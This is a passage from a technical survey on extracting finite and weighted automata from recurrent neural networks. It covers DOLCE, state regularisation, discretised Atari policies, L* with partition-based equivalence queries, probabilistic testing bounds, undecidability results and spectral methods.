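The ideal update replaces h with the most likely true state. During training, DOLCE instead uses the weighted average Σᵢ pᵢcᵢ, which changes smoothly with the weights. Suppose the true states are the toy network's four values, all equally likely beforehand, and the hidden state is 0.45. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average is 0.453, so the update barely changes the hidden state. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the average is 0.404, close to the most likely state, 0.4.

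Gradient descent adjusts the weights, the true states, their variances and their priors together, to minimise

E − λ Σᵢ qᵢ ln qᵢ.

E is the error on the training strings, and the other term is λ times the entropy of the priors. Entropy is lower when fewer states have substantial priors, so the user can start with more states than necessary and let training discard some. Das and Mozer also made the overall noise level depend on E. As the error approaches zero, so do the variances, and the hidden states become discrete.

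Das and Mozer compared five approaches on the Tomita languages: an ordinary network, one with rounding as in Zeng and colleagues' method, one with clustering added after training, and two versions of DOLCE. The simpler version clustered the hidden states without using the error E. They ran each approach ten times per language, training on 50 to 150 strings of at most 5 to 10 symbols and testing on 3,000 others. Both versions of DOLCE made fewer errors than the other three, and the version described above did best. However, Das and Mozer replaced every run that failed to learn its training strings, so the comparison does not show how often each method fails.

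DOLCE can help even when its assumption does not hold exactly. Das and Mozer tested it on predicting the next operation in a record of software development, data they thought a small automaton probably could not describe. In their early results, DOLCE was at least three times as accurate as an ordinary network.

### State-regularised networks

Wang and Niepert (2019), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied a similar weighted average to gated networks. The network learns k vectors s₁ to sₖ, called centroids, along with its weights. At each step the usual recurrent function produces a provisional hidden state u, and a softmax turns its similarity to each centroid into a probability:

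αᵢ = exp(u·sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(u·sⱼ/τ).

The next hidden state is the weighted average Σᵢ αᵢsᵢ. The temperature τ controls how much of the weight goes to a single centroid. An alternative formula, which is easier to follow on the toy network's values, replaces u·sᵢ with −|u − sᵢ|. With those four values as the centroids and u = 0.45, the probabilities are as follows.

| Temperature τ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | New hidden state |
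|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.489 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.447 |
| 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.401 |

Wang and Niepert prove that as the temperature τ approaches 0, a GRU of this kind becomes a DFA. How low the temperature must be depends on the scale of the similarities. With 100 hidden units, the dot products for two centroids can easily differ by 10, which at τ = 1 makes one centroid about 22,000 times as probable as the other. In their GRU for language 1, the transitions were almost those of a DFA at temperatures up to 1. *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions* (2022), an extended version of the work, describes two more ways to approximate the choice of a single centroid, soft argmax and Gumbel softmax.

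To extract the automaton, Wang and Niepert run the network on strings, move it to the most probable centroid after each symbol, and count the transitions. With 50 centroids available, this produced the minimal DFA for languages 1 to 4 and 7, and the networks used no more centroids than the DFA has states. They did not test languages 5 and 6 because an ordinary GRU had not learned them within an hour. K-means had failed on GRUs for these same two languages, so the experiment does not show whether learned centroids would have done better.

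In an LSTM, the memory cell carries information from step to step without passing through the centroids. Wang and Niepert use this to make the network count in the cell rather than in the hidden activations. They trained LSTMs to recognise balanced parentheses nested up to five deep, and tested them on strings nested 10 to 20 deep with at most 100 symbols. An ordinary LSTM misclassified 33.4% of these strings and a state-regularised one 25.5%. The error fell to 0.1% when the state-regularised LSTM also had peephole connections, which let the gates read the memory cell.

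That comparison lacks an ordinary LSTM with peepholes, so some of the improvement may come from the peepholes alone. Wang and Niepert did include one for palindromes of up to 100 symbols, where adding state regularisation reduced the error from 28.4% to 10.5%. In the parentheses network, the activations mostly used two centroids, one for accepting and one for rejecting, while the cell stored the nesting depth. An automaton built only from the centroids would therefore omit the nesting depth.

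### Inserting a bottleneck into a trained network

All these networks have to learn their task with the discrete states already in place. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, could not train networks with discrete states to play Atari games well from scratch, so they took ordinary GRU networks that could already play and made them discrete. A network that plays a game is called a policy. At each step it receives an image, computes a feature vector from it, updates its hidden state and chooses an action.

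1. Run the trained policy and record its hidden states and image features.
2. Train one autoencoder on the hidden states and another on the features. An autoencoder consists of an encoder E, which compresses a vector, and a decoder D, which reconstructs it. Here each unit of the compressed code must be −1, 0 or 1, so the reconstruction is D(round(E(h))).
3. Insert the autoencoders into the policy, so that every hidden state and feature vector passes through a discrete code.
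4. If the score drops, fine-tune the whole network to reproduce the original policy's probabilities for each action.
5. Run the new network and record each code, the code of the next image, the resulting code and the action.
6. Build a state machine from these records and minimise it.

The result is a Moore machine, a finite automaton with an output for each state, in this case an action. A DFA is a Moore machine whose only outputs are accept and reject.

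The rounding in step 2 causes the same training problem that Zeng and colleagues had, and Koul and colleagues solve it in much the same way, by letting the gradient pass straight through the rounding. They also change the encoder's last activation function to 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x), which is flat around x = 0 and so produces the middle value more easily than an ordinary hyperbolic tangent.

On the Tomita languages, the method recovered the minimal DFA for languages 1 to 4 and 7 with codes of either 8 or 16 units. For language 5 it did so only with 16 units, and with 8 the minimised machine had 115 states. For language 6 the machines had 11 or 12 states instead of three, but the GRU was only 99% accurate on that language.

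On six Atari games, Koul and colleagues tried four combinations of code sizes. The ranges in the table cover all four.

| Game | Original score | Score after insertion | Score after any fine-tuning | States | States after minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
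| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

A hidden-state code of 64 units has about 3 × 10³⁰ possible values, so even the largest machines use very few of them. Four of the policies scored as well as before, or nearly so. The policies for Breakout and Space Invaders lost a large part of their scores because the autoencoders reconstructed rare situations badly. In Breakout, for example, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board, but the discrete network never does, and the game times out.

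### Reading the Atari machines

Koul and colleagues concluded that the Pong policy needs no memory, because in its minimised machine each image code led to the same next state whatever the current state was. The machines for Bowling and Freeway had only one image code, so those policies ignore the screen. The Freeway policy moves up at every step.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found the minimised machines misleading because single states combined unrelated game situations. They returned to the unminimised machines and simplified only the drawing, for example by replacing an unbranched chain of states with one arrow. This leaves the decision points, the states from which different images lead to different next states.

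One of their Boxing machines had 1,274 states and no decision points, so it played a single fixed sequence of actions. Minimisation reduced it to 19 states, all of them decision points. This can happen because the recorded machines lack almost all possible transitions. With 1,270 image codes, there are about 1.6 million combinations of state and image, and a fixed sequence visits only about one per state. The minimisation algorithm can fill in the missing transitions in whatever way lets it merge the most states.

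The Pong result has the same weakness. If no image occurs twice, any fixed sequence that uses three different actions reduces to three states, one per action. Each image simply leads to the state for the next action. A three-state machine therefore shows that a table matching images to actions could play the same game, but not that the network works like such a table.

Danesh and colleagues tested whether the decisions mattered in machines that had decision points. They removed branches one at a time, sent the machine down the most frequent branch instead, and kept each change if the score did not drop. In one Pong machine, a decision point chose between three loops according to tiny differences in the ball's position, which depended on whether the round was odd or even. Removing all but one loop did not lower the score. After pruning, the machines for all seven Atari games they studied had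 no decision points left and still scored as well as before, so the original policies had responded to the images without needing to.

These games were deterministic, so some fixed sequence of actions is always good enough. In control tasks with random variation, some decision points remained. In CartPole, where the player balances a pole on a moving cart, a four-state machine with two decision points still scored a perfect 500. It chooses between left and right mainly by the pole's velocity and angle, a rule that a person can understand and check.

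The Lunar Lander machines still had 184 or 230 decision points after pruning, depending on the code size. Minimisation, which should preserve behaviour, lowered one machine's score from 205 to 147, probably because new landings needed transitions that the algorithm had filled in. In randomised versions of the Atari games, different episodes passed through mostly different states, and the machines were unreadable. Danesh and colleagues can't yet tell whether the method is at fault or whether the policies store many separate sequences and follow the nearest one.

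### Which network the automaton describes

Networks with discrete states are not necessarily less accurate. Wang and Niepert's best state-regularised LSTM misclassified 9.2% of film reviews, compared with 10.1% for an ordinary LSTM. In another test on reviews, each pass through the training data took 7 to 14% longer with state regularisation. But the automaton describes the network trained with centroids, which may solve the task differently from an ordinary LSTM, so it is of little help to someone who wants to understand an ordinary LSTM already in use.

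Koul and colleagues' method comes closer to describing an existing network, because its fine-tuning is meant to reproduce the original's behaviour. The evidence that it does so is mainly game scores, and two players can get the same score with different moves. A better measure of fidelity would be how often the discrete network chooses the same action as the original, but the paper does not report this. In Breakout, the machine scores lower than the original, so it describes a different and weaker player.

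Kolen objected more fundamentally to the claim that Zeng and colleagues' networks cluster their own states. He argued that the step function forces every hidden state into a corner of the cube, just as a digital circuit "clusters" its states. He is right that finding discrete points in such a network is not a discovery, but the activation function does not determine which corners the network uses or how input symbols move it between them. Training left the network for language 4 using six of the 16 corners, with transitions that reduce to the correct automaton.

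Kolen accepts that the complaint matters less when the goal is to obtain the automaton itself. But he questions the need for a network at all in that case, since efficient algorithms for learning regular languages already existed, including one Dana Angluin published in 1987.

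## Extracting an automaton by querying the network

Vahed and Omlin (2004), in *A Machine Learning Method for Extracting Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks*, learned automata from a network's outputs alone, hoping to represent the network more faithfully. They argued that clustering takes so much computation that researchers have to limit the number of clusters or the extent of the search, and that the resulting automaton may therefore misrepresent the network, perhaps even on the training strings.

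As Jacobsson describes it, their method records whether the network accepts each string up to a certain length. This soon becomes impractical. Two automata with k states each are equivalent if they agree on all strings up to length 2k − 2. Language 4, with four states, requires 127 strings of at most six symbols. A ten-state language over three letters requires about 580 million. Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, L*, needs far fewer because it uses the answers it already has to choose the next string.

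### L* on the toy network

L* learns a regular language from a "teacher" that answers two types of question. A membership query asks whether a given string is in the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed DFA is correct, and if it is not, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a string the DFA misclassifies. In extraction, the network is the teacher, and the language to learn is the set of strings the network accepts, including any it accepts by mistake.

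L* keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row is labelled with a prefix and each column with a suffix, and each entry records whether the string formed by joining them is accepted. The main rows represent states. Each main row has an extended row for every symbol, which shows where that symbol leads from that state. L* proposes a DFA once the table meets two conditions.

- The table is closed if every extended row matches some main row. If one doesn't, L* makes it a main row.
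- The table is consistent if, whenever two main rows match, they still match after the same symbol follows both prefixes. If they don't, L* adds a suffix that separates the two prefixes.

For the toy network, the table starts with the empty string as its only prefix and only suffix. The network accepts the empty string, 0 and 1, so all rows match and L* proposes a one-state DFA that accepts everything. Suppose the teacher returns the counterexample 000. L* then adds 0, 00 and 000 as main rows.

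The table is now inconsistent. The rows for the empty string and 00 match, but appending 0 to these prefixes gives 0, which the network accepts, and 000, which it rejects. L* therefore adds the suffix 0. The rows for the empty string and 0 still match, but appending 0 gives 0 and 00, whose rows now differ in the new column. L* therefore adds the suffix 00, which completes the table.

| Prefix | Verdict with no suffix | Verdict with suffix 0 | Verdict with suffix 00 | State |
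|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Accept | Accept | Accept | q₀ |
| 0 | Accept | Accept | Reject | q₁ |
| 00 | Accept | Reject | Reject | q₂ |
| 000 | Reject | Reject | Reject | q₃ |
| 1, 01 and 001 (extended) | Accept | Accept | Accept | q₀ |
| 0000 and 0001 (extended) | Reject | Reject | Reject | q₃ |

The DFA follows directly from the table and is minimal. A 1 leads from q₂ to q₀, for example, because the row for 001 matches the row for the empty string. The table has 27 entries, but many repeat a string found elsewhere in it, so the network had to classify only 19 strings.

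If two rows differ, some suffix separates their prefixes, so the prefixes are not equivalent for the network. L* therefore never proposes more states than the network's language requires. Prefixes with matching rows may also not be equivalent, since the table may not yet contain a suffix that separates them, but a later counterexample can split them. State merging has no such way to undo a wrong merge. Weiss and colleagues note that if the language is regular and the teacher always answers correctly, L* finds the minimal DFA in time polynomial in the number of states, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample.

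### Answering the equivalence query

A network can answer any membership query by classifying one string, but an equivalence query covers all strings. A program can compare two DFAs by running them side by side and checking the finitely many pairs of states they reach. A network with continuous units may keep reaching new hidden states, so this comparison may never end.

Weiss and colleagues solved this problem approximately by dividing the hidden states into regions and comparing the proposed DFA with the automaton that this partition defines. Earlier methods returned such an automaton as their result, but this one uses it only to look for counterexamples. Each equivalence query has the following steps.

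1. Start with the whole state space as one region or, in later queries, with the partition from the previous query.
2. Search the regions breadth first, as in the grid method, while running the proposed DFA on the same strings. On the first visit to each region, note which state the DFA is in.
3. If the network and the DFA give different verdicts on a string during the search, return that string to L* as a counterexample.
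4. If the search returns to a region while the DFA is in a different state from before, take the two prefixes u and v that led there. Find a suffix s for which the DFA classifies us and vs differently. There always is one, because L* proposes only minimal DFAs.
5. Run the network on us and vs. If the DFA is wrong about either string, return that string as a counterexample.
6. If the DFA is right about both, the partition is too coarse. Split the region so that the hidden states after u and v lie in different parts, and repeat the search.
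7. If the search ends without a conflict, accept the DFA.

Suppose L* has proposed the correct four-state DFA for the toy network, and the partition still consists of one region. The search starts with the network at 0.1 and the DFA in q₀. Reading a 0 takes the network to 0.4, which is in the same region, but takes the DFA to q₁. The suffix 00 separates the two DFA states, because the DFA accepts 00 and rejects 000. The network classifies both strings the same way, so the partition is wrong, and the algorithm splits the region halfway between 0.1 and 0.4. Two more conflicts lead to splits between 0.4 and 0.6 and between 0.6 and 0.9. The search then finishes with four regions and accepts the DFA.

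When the network has several hidden units, a support vector machine draws the boundary. This classifier places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest points on either side. Each split adds only one region regardless of the number of hidden units, whereas the number of regions in the grid method grows exponentially with the number of units.

With a partition this coarse, the search can also accept a wrong DFA. In the toy network, it would have accepted the first proposed DFA, which accepts every string. From state 0.1, reading a 0 leads to state 0.4 and reading a 1 leads back to 0.1. Both states are accepting and lie in the only region, so the search stops before it reaches 0.9.

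Weiss and colleagues therefore took two precautions. They checked each proposal against two strings chosen beforehand, one accepted and one rejected, or, in some later experiments, against 100 short random strings. They also made the first split much finer than the others. For this split, they found the ten hidden units on which the conflicting states differ most and divided the range of each in two, which gives up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 regions.

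### Results on regular languages

In the 2018 experiments, Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU with two layers of 100 units on each of the seven Tomita languages. Their method returned the correct DFA for each language in under two seconds.

For the 2022 extended version of the paper, Weiss and colleagues generated 30 random languages with five or ten states over three or five letters. They trained three LSTMs and three GRUs on each language, 180 networks in all, and limited each extraction to 30 seconds. They also ran the grid method with two intervals per unit for up to 500 seconds, and k-means with up to 31 clusters, keeping the automaton that did best on the network's test strings.

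The table gives averages over ten networks for the ten-state languages. Fidelity is measured on random strings of length 100. The last column gives the share of those strings that the grid's incomplete automata could classify.

| Network | Units per layer | Network's accuracy | States found with L* | Fidelity with L* | Fidelity with k-means | Coverage of the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 50 | 91% | 68 | 88% | 65% | 44% |
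| LSTM | 100 | 99% | 23 | 99% | 75% | 32% |
| LSTM | 500 | 100% | 10 | 100% | 89% | 0% |
| GRU | 50 | 94% | 76 | 92% | 84% | 27% |
| GRU | 100 | 100% | 23 | 100% | 94% | 34% |
| GRU | 500 | 100% | 10 | 100% | 99% | 0% |

L* had the least difficulty with the largest networks, which were the hardest for the grid. L* works more easily when the network has learned the language well, and the networks with 500 units had learned it best. A network that makes errors accepts a more complicated language than the one it was trained on, so L* needs more states to describe it.

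K-means did as well as L* on the GRUs for five-state languages, but worse on every kind of LSTM. Weiss and colleagues do not determine why. The limit on the number of clusters may explain part of the gap on the ten-state languages. For the GRUs with 100 units, the best automaton always came from 31 clusters, the most they tried, so more clusters might have helped.

Without the precautions against early acceptance, the method usually accepted the first DFA that L* proposed. For the GRUs with 100 units and ten-state languages, the extracted automata then averaged fewer than two states, and fidelity fell from 100% to 54%.

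### Finding errors that test sets miss

For the Tomita languages, the partition is hardly necessary. When Weiss and colleagues answered equivalence queries only with random strings, up to 1,000 per query, they extracted all seven languages correctly in about ten seconds each. In their own method, the first counterexamples for languages 3, 4 and 7 came from the 100 random strings, not from the partition.

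Random strings are much less useful when the network accepts very few of them. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM to recognise strings of letters and balanced parentheses. Both networks classified all of their roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. A DFA can recognise this language only up to a fixed nesting depth. Each method had 400 seconds to extract a DFA from each network.

| Network | Source of counterexamples | Counterexamples found | Greatest depth handled correctly | Fidelity on training strings |
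|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Partition | 10 | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | Random strings | 2 | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | Partition | 9 | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | Random strings | 3 | 3 | 94.19% |

Most of the counterexamples from the partition were as short as possible, such as (()) and then ((())), and L* learned one more level of nesting from each. For the LSTM, random testing took almost four minutes to find its third counterexample, a string of 24 symbols, most of them irrelevant letters.

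Unlike the earlier counterexamples, the ninth for the GRU had unbalanced parentheses, and the network wrongly accepted it. After this, the extracted DFA no longer matched the intended language at any depth. The network had learned accidental features of its deeply nested training strings, which its perfect score on them had not revealed.

An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses gave a clearer example. It had classified 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings without an error. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted 25.net, 2hs.net and 5x.nem, none of which has an @ sign. The last also lacks a valid ending. Random testing found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. Weiss and colleagues say they often found such errors in networks with perfect test scores.

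The method found these errors in the email network, but it did not produce an automaton that described what the network had learned. After about three minutes, L* proposed a DFA with 134 states, whose agreement with the network on the training strings was close to chance.

### Networks with many errors

L* takes every classification by the network as correct, so even one accidental error can add many states to the automaton. Suppose the toy network wrongly accepted a single string of 20 symbols. To reproduce this mistake, a DFA would have to track whether the input so far matched the start of that string, which could take up to 21 additional states. A clustering method would probably miss the error and return the simpler automaton.

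To test extraction, Weiss and colleagues trained networks on languages defined by ten-state DFAs over a ten-letter alphabet. These networks reached only 74 to 79% accuracy. For the LSTMs with 50 units per layer, the DFAs extracted after 50 seconds averaged 116 states and agreed with the networks on 85% of strings of length 1,000. After 1,000 seconds, the DFAs averaged 810 states, too many for a person to check by hand, and agreement had risen to only 90%.

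Almost all of that time went into the observation table. An equivalence query took less than 1.5 seconds on average, but in every 1,000-second run L* took more than five minutes to produce at least one new proposal. Weiss and colleagues suggest replacing L* with a more efficient variant, such as the TTT algorithm. The partitions hardly changed during these runs. They ended with about 1,030 regions, and the first split alone can produce 1,024.

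L* also can't finish when the language isn't regular, but the sequence of DFAs it proposes can still be informative. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict the next symbol in strings of the form aⁿbⁿ, then applied a threshold to its probabilities so that it accepted or rejected strings. The successive DFAs recognised the language up to larger and larger n, reaching 20 in 400 seconds. Daniel Yellin and Gail Weiss later used such sequences of DFAs to infer a context-free grammar, which can describe nesting to any depth.

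### What acceptance means

Every state of an accepted DFA reflects a difference that the network makes between strings, so the network's language needs at least that many states and may need more. Weiss and colleagues state that the DFA and the network may differ even when the DFA agrees with the partition.

In their own experiments, for example, the 2018 GRU for language 6 classified only 99.94% of its validation strings correctly, yet the method accepted the correct DFA for that language. The DFA and the network therefore disagreed on the remaining 0.06% of those strings.

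The altered toy network shows how this can happen. Each 1 at the start of a string raises the hidden state by 0.01, so after thirty 1s the network wrongly rejects a string that continues with 00. The search applies one 1 and reaches 0.11. This is in the same region as 0.1, and the DFA is still in q₀, so the search goes no further. It accepts the correct DFA for language 4 and misses the drift, as the grid method did at q = 4. Random testing would almost certainly miss the error too, because fewer than one in 100 million random strings of length 100 would trigger it.

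### Random testing with a guarantee

Random testing can give a probabilistic bound on how often the DFA and the network disagree. Franz Mayr and Sergio Yovine took this approach in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* (2018). According to Weiss and colleagues, Mayr and Yovine ran L* with random strings in place of a true equivalence query and analysed the result in the framework of "probably approximately correct" learning. Their method needs no access to the hidden states, so it works on any type of network.

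The basic calculation is short. Suppose the DFA and the network disagree on a share ε of the strings, weighted by how likely the tester is to draw each one. The probability that m independent test strings all miss the disagreement is

(1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ e^(−εm).

To keep this probability below δ, testing m ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ) strings is enough. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this is 300 strings. L* usually makes several equivalence queries, and each one is another chance to accept a bad DFA. A standard remedy is to allow the i-th query an error probability of δ/2ⁱ, so that the total stays below δ. The tenth query then needs about 990 strings.

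If a DFA passes, the tester can be 95% confident that it agrees with the network on at least 99% of strings drawn in the same way. This guarantee is weak for languages that contain few of the possible strings. For language 2, a DFA that rejects everything agrees with a perfect network on 99.7% of the strings up to length 10. It therefore meets the 99% threshold, and it would pass a test of 300 random strings about 41% of the time.

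Drawing strings from the network's predictions produces more strings that the network accepts, but long counterexamples slow L* down. Weiss and colleagues tried this with a GRU trained to predict strings with three kinds of brackets. The first counterexample had 57 symbols, and L* did not complete another proposal within 400 seconds. With a limit of ten symbols, L* made 23 proposals in all, but the last still accepted `]]]}`, which the network rejects. The partition method produced a cleaner sequence of DFAs until it encountered the network's errors.

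### How hard an exact answer is

No exact equivalence test can work for all networks, at least if they calculate with unlimited precision. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) proved this in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* for networks with rectified linear units, which they compared with probabilistic automata. Both the networks and the automata they studied assign a number to each string.

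The proof relies on an earlier result that such a network can simulate any computer program, with one hidden unit that changes from 0 to 1 if the program halts. Marzouk and de la Higuera connected this unit to the output. Until the program halts, the network gives the string of n a's the value 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, as a one-state automaton does. If the program halts, the values change. The network and the automaton are therefore equivalent exactly when the program runs forever, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it does. No algorithm can compute a distance between them either, because the distance is zero exactly when they are equivalent.

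L* compares a network with a DFA, which only accepts or rejects strings. Marzouk and de la Higuera list as open the question of whether an algorithm can decide if the two are equivalent when the network accepts every string whose value reaches a given threshold. Another result in their paper seems to settle this for networks with rectified linear units, because it shows that no algorithm can decide whether such a network gives any string a value above the threshold. A general equivalence test could decide this by comparing the network with a DFA that rejects every string, so no such test can exist.

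Limiting the length of the strings makes the comparison possible but not necessarily fast. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that deciding equivalence on strings of up to m symbols is at least as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. Their proof uses a one-letter alphabet, which has only m + 1 such strings. The problem still counts as hard because m can be enormous compared with the number of digits needed to write it, so the result does not mean that short strings are hard to check.

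But if the network's values are probabilities that add up to 1 over all strings, an algorithm can decide whether the network and a probabilistic automaton ever differ by more than c on a single string. It goes through the strings until those it has checked account for at least 1 − c of the total probability under both models. Each remaining string has a probability of at most c under either model, so the two probabilities can't differ by more than c.

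Even this question is NP-hard when restricted to strings up to a given length, so it probably has no fast algorithm. The proof uses a trivial network that ignores its hidden state and gives all strings of the same length the same probability. The difficulty comes from the automaton, which encodes a logical formula in many parallel paths. A DFA follows only one path per string, so the proof does not apply to the comparisons that L* requires.

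Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have finitely many hidden states and an exact test is possible in principle. But 50 units stored in 32 bits each allow 2¹⁶⁰⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one. A practical test would have to prove that whole regions of hidden states behave alike, as Blair and Pollack's procedure does when a computer can carry it out exactly.

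## Extracting weighted and probabilistic automata from networks that predict the next symbol

A network that predicts the next symbol also gives every string a probability, which is the product of the probabilities it gives to each symbol in turn and to the end of the string. A DFA can describe such a network only after someone has chosen a threshold, and it then records which symbols may come next but not how likely they are. With the threshold of 0.3 that Servan-Schreiber and colleagues used, an output of 0.35 counts the same as one of 0.95. Weighted and probabilistic automata avoid this loss because they return numbers.

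### Weighted automata and the Hankel matrix

A weighted automaton with n states consists of a row vector α, an n × n matrix M(a) for each symbol a, and a column vector β. It gives the string a₁a₂…aₘ the value

f(a₁a₂…aₘ) = α M(a₁) M(a₂) … M(aₘ) β.

The initial vector α puts a weight on each state, each symbol's matrix changes the weights, and the final vector β turns them into a single number. A DFA is a special case in which α has a 1 only for the start state, each row of a symbol's matrix has a 1 only for the next state, and β has a 1 only for each accepting state. In general, several states can have nonzero weights at once, and weights can be negative.

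In a probabilistic automaton the weights are probabilities. The entries of α add up to 1, and for each state, the sum of its final weight and the weights of its outgoing transitions is also 1. Marzouk and de la Higuera note that these automata are equivalent to hidden Markov models, which emit symbols while moving at random among states an observer can't see.

Suppose f assigns the string of n a's probability (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹. A weighted automaton with one state can compute f, with α = 1, M(a) = 1/2 and β = 1/2. The Hankel matrix of f shows that one state is enough. It has a row for every prefix u and a column for every suffix v, and the entry where they meet is f(uv), the value of the joined string.

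| Prefix | No suffix | Suffix a | Suffix aa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| a | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| aa | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |

Each row is half the row above it, so the matrix has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. By a theorem from the 1970s, a weighted automaton can compute f if and only if the Hankel matrix has finite rank, and the rank is the smallest number of states needed. For one direction, suppose an automaton with n states computes f. The entry for u and v is then a row of n numbers, the weights after reading u, multiplied by a column of n numbers that depends only on v. The whole matrix is therefore a product of two matrices with an inner dimension of n, so its rank can't exceed n.

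The minimum number of states here is the number of linearly independent rows, rather than the number of different rows as in the Myhill–Nerode theorem. For example, a generator might pick one of two states with equal probability and stay there. It adds another a with probability 1/2 in state 1 and 1/4 in state 2, and otherwise stops. Its Hankel matrix has rank two. But the probability that the string ends is 0.625 at the start, then 0.583, 0.550, 0.528 and 0.515 after one to four a's, and it keeps falling towards 0.5 without repeating. An automaton with a single set of next-symbol probabilities for each state would therefore need infinitely many states to match the generator.

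### Factorising the network's Hankel matrix

The proof of the theorem also gives a method for building the automaton from a finite block of the matrix. Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018) applied this method to trained networks in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, using only the networks' outputs.

1. Draw random strings and collect all their prefixes and all their suffixes.
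2. Fill a block H with the network's value for each prefix u joined to each suffix v. For each symbol a, fill a second block Hₐ with its values for the strings uav.
3. Choose a rank r and factorise H into A × B, where A has r columns and B has r rows.
4. Set M(a) = A⁺HₐB⁺. Multiply the row of H for the empty prefix by B⁺ to get α, and multiply A⁺ by the column for the empty suffix to get β.

A⁺ and B⁺ are pseudo-inverses, which are used in place of inverses when a matrix is not square. In the one-state example, if the only prefixes and suffixes are the empty string and a, H has the rows (1/2, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/8). It factorises into the column (1, 1/2) and the row (1/2, 1/4). Every entry of Hₐ is half the matching entry of H, so M(a) = 1/2, and the other two formulas give α = 1 and β = 1/2.

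A trained network's values are never this exact. If the network returned 0.13 instead of 0.125 for aa, H would have rank two. The factorisation therefore uses a singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into rank-one parts ordered by size. Here the sizes are 0.626 and 0.004, and choosing r = 1 drops the second part as noise.

Ayache and colleagues tested the method on GRUs trained on 48 problems from the PAutomaC competition. The strings in these problems come from probabilistic machines with 6 to 73 states. They tried ranks from 1 to 100. One of their measures was perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the likely strings higher probabilities. The automaton's perplexity was close to the network's on all but two problems.

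They also measured how well the automaton ranks the next symbols. To compute the score, they divide the network's probability for each of the automaton's top five choices by log₂(i + 1), where i is the choice's rank, add up the results, and divide the sum by the highest possible sum. Suppose only the top two choices count, the network's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the automaton swaps the first two symbols. The score is then (0.3 + 0.6/1.585) / (0.6 + 0.3/1.585) = 0.86.

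The rankings were less uniform than the perplexities. The paper's table has results on the competition's test strings for 47 problems. The ranking score was above 0.9 for 28 of them, but below 0.8 for 12, and the lowest was 0.44. Each score is the best from many settings, selected using the same test strings.

Negative values help to explain the gap. The method does not guarantee that the automaton's values are probabilities, and on 14 problems the automaton with the best perplexity gave negative values to more than a fifth of the test strings. These included all 12 problems with low ranking scores. Ayache and colleagues replaced each negative value with 10⁻³⁰ and argued that the affected strings must be extremely unlikely, since the perplexity stayed low. That is probably right, but it means that the automaton's behaviour on a large share of the strings has little effect on perplexity.

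### L* with a tolerance

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, preferred automata that are always in exactly one state and have fixed next-symbol probabilities for each state. Such an automaton is easier to follow than a weighted one, and its values are always valid probabilities.

Ordinary L* would keep adding states, because it gives two prefixes separate states if any entry in their rows differs, and a network can produce an unlimited number of slightly different probabilities. Weiss and colleagues therefore treat two rows as equal if no entry differs by more than a tolerance t. Each entry is the probability of the last symbol given everything before it, rather than the probability of the whole string, which would shrink towards zero as strings got longer and make all long prefixes look alike.

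A tolerance makes it harder to group rows into states. With t = 0.1, the two-state generator's row for three a's (0.528) counts as equal to the rows for no a's (0.625) and four a's (0.515), but those two rows do not count as equal to each other. If the first group contains zero to three a's, another a keeps most of its members in the group but takes the row for three a's out of it. Splitting the group until the automaton is deterministic leaves five states, for zero to four a's. Grouping all rows with at least one a instead gives only two states. The algorithm groups similar rows, then splits the groups until each symbol leads from a group to only one group and all rows in a group are within t of one another. It does not guarantee the smallest automaton.

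To answer equivalence queries, the algorithm samples strings from the network and the automaton, up to 500 in these experiments, and checks every prefix. It can also stop early, and even then the automaton's probabilities are within t of the network's for every prefix in the table.

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on LSTMs. It recovered the correct states and transitions for probabilistic versions of all seven Tomita languages, taking about a minute for each. They also tested it on ten problems from another competition, SPiCe, and on three languages that require unlimited memory of the past. The table gives word error rates, the share of positions where the automaton and the network disagree on the most likely next symbol. An n-gram model predicts from only the last n − 1 symbols. For the spectral and n-gram models, the table shows the best results from several sizes.

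| Training data | L* with tolerance | Spectral method | n-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPiCe 0 | 8.4% | 5.3% | 9.6% |
| SPiCe 2 | 8.0% | 26.3% | 27.8% |
| SPiCe 3 | 32.7% | 46.6% | 46.0% |
| SPiCe 4 (English verbs, letter by letter) | 30.1% | 45.3% | 9.9% |
| SPiCe 9 | 50.3% | 30.3% | 12.3% |
| SPiCe 14 | 44.2% | 53.1% | 7.9% |
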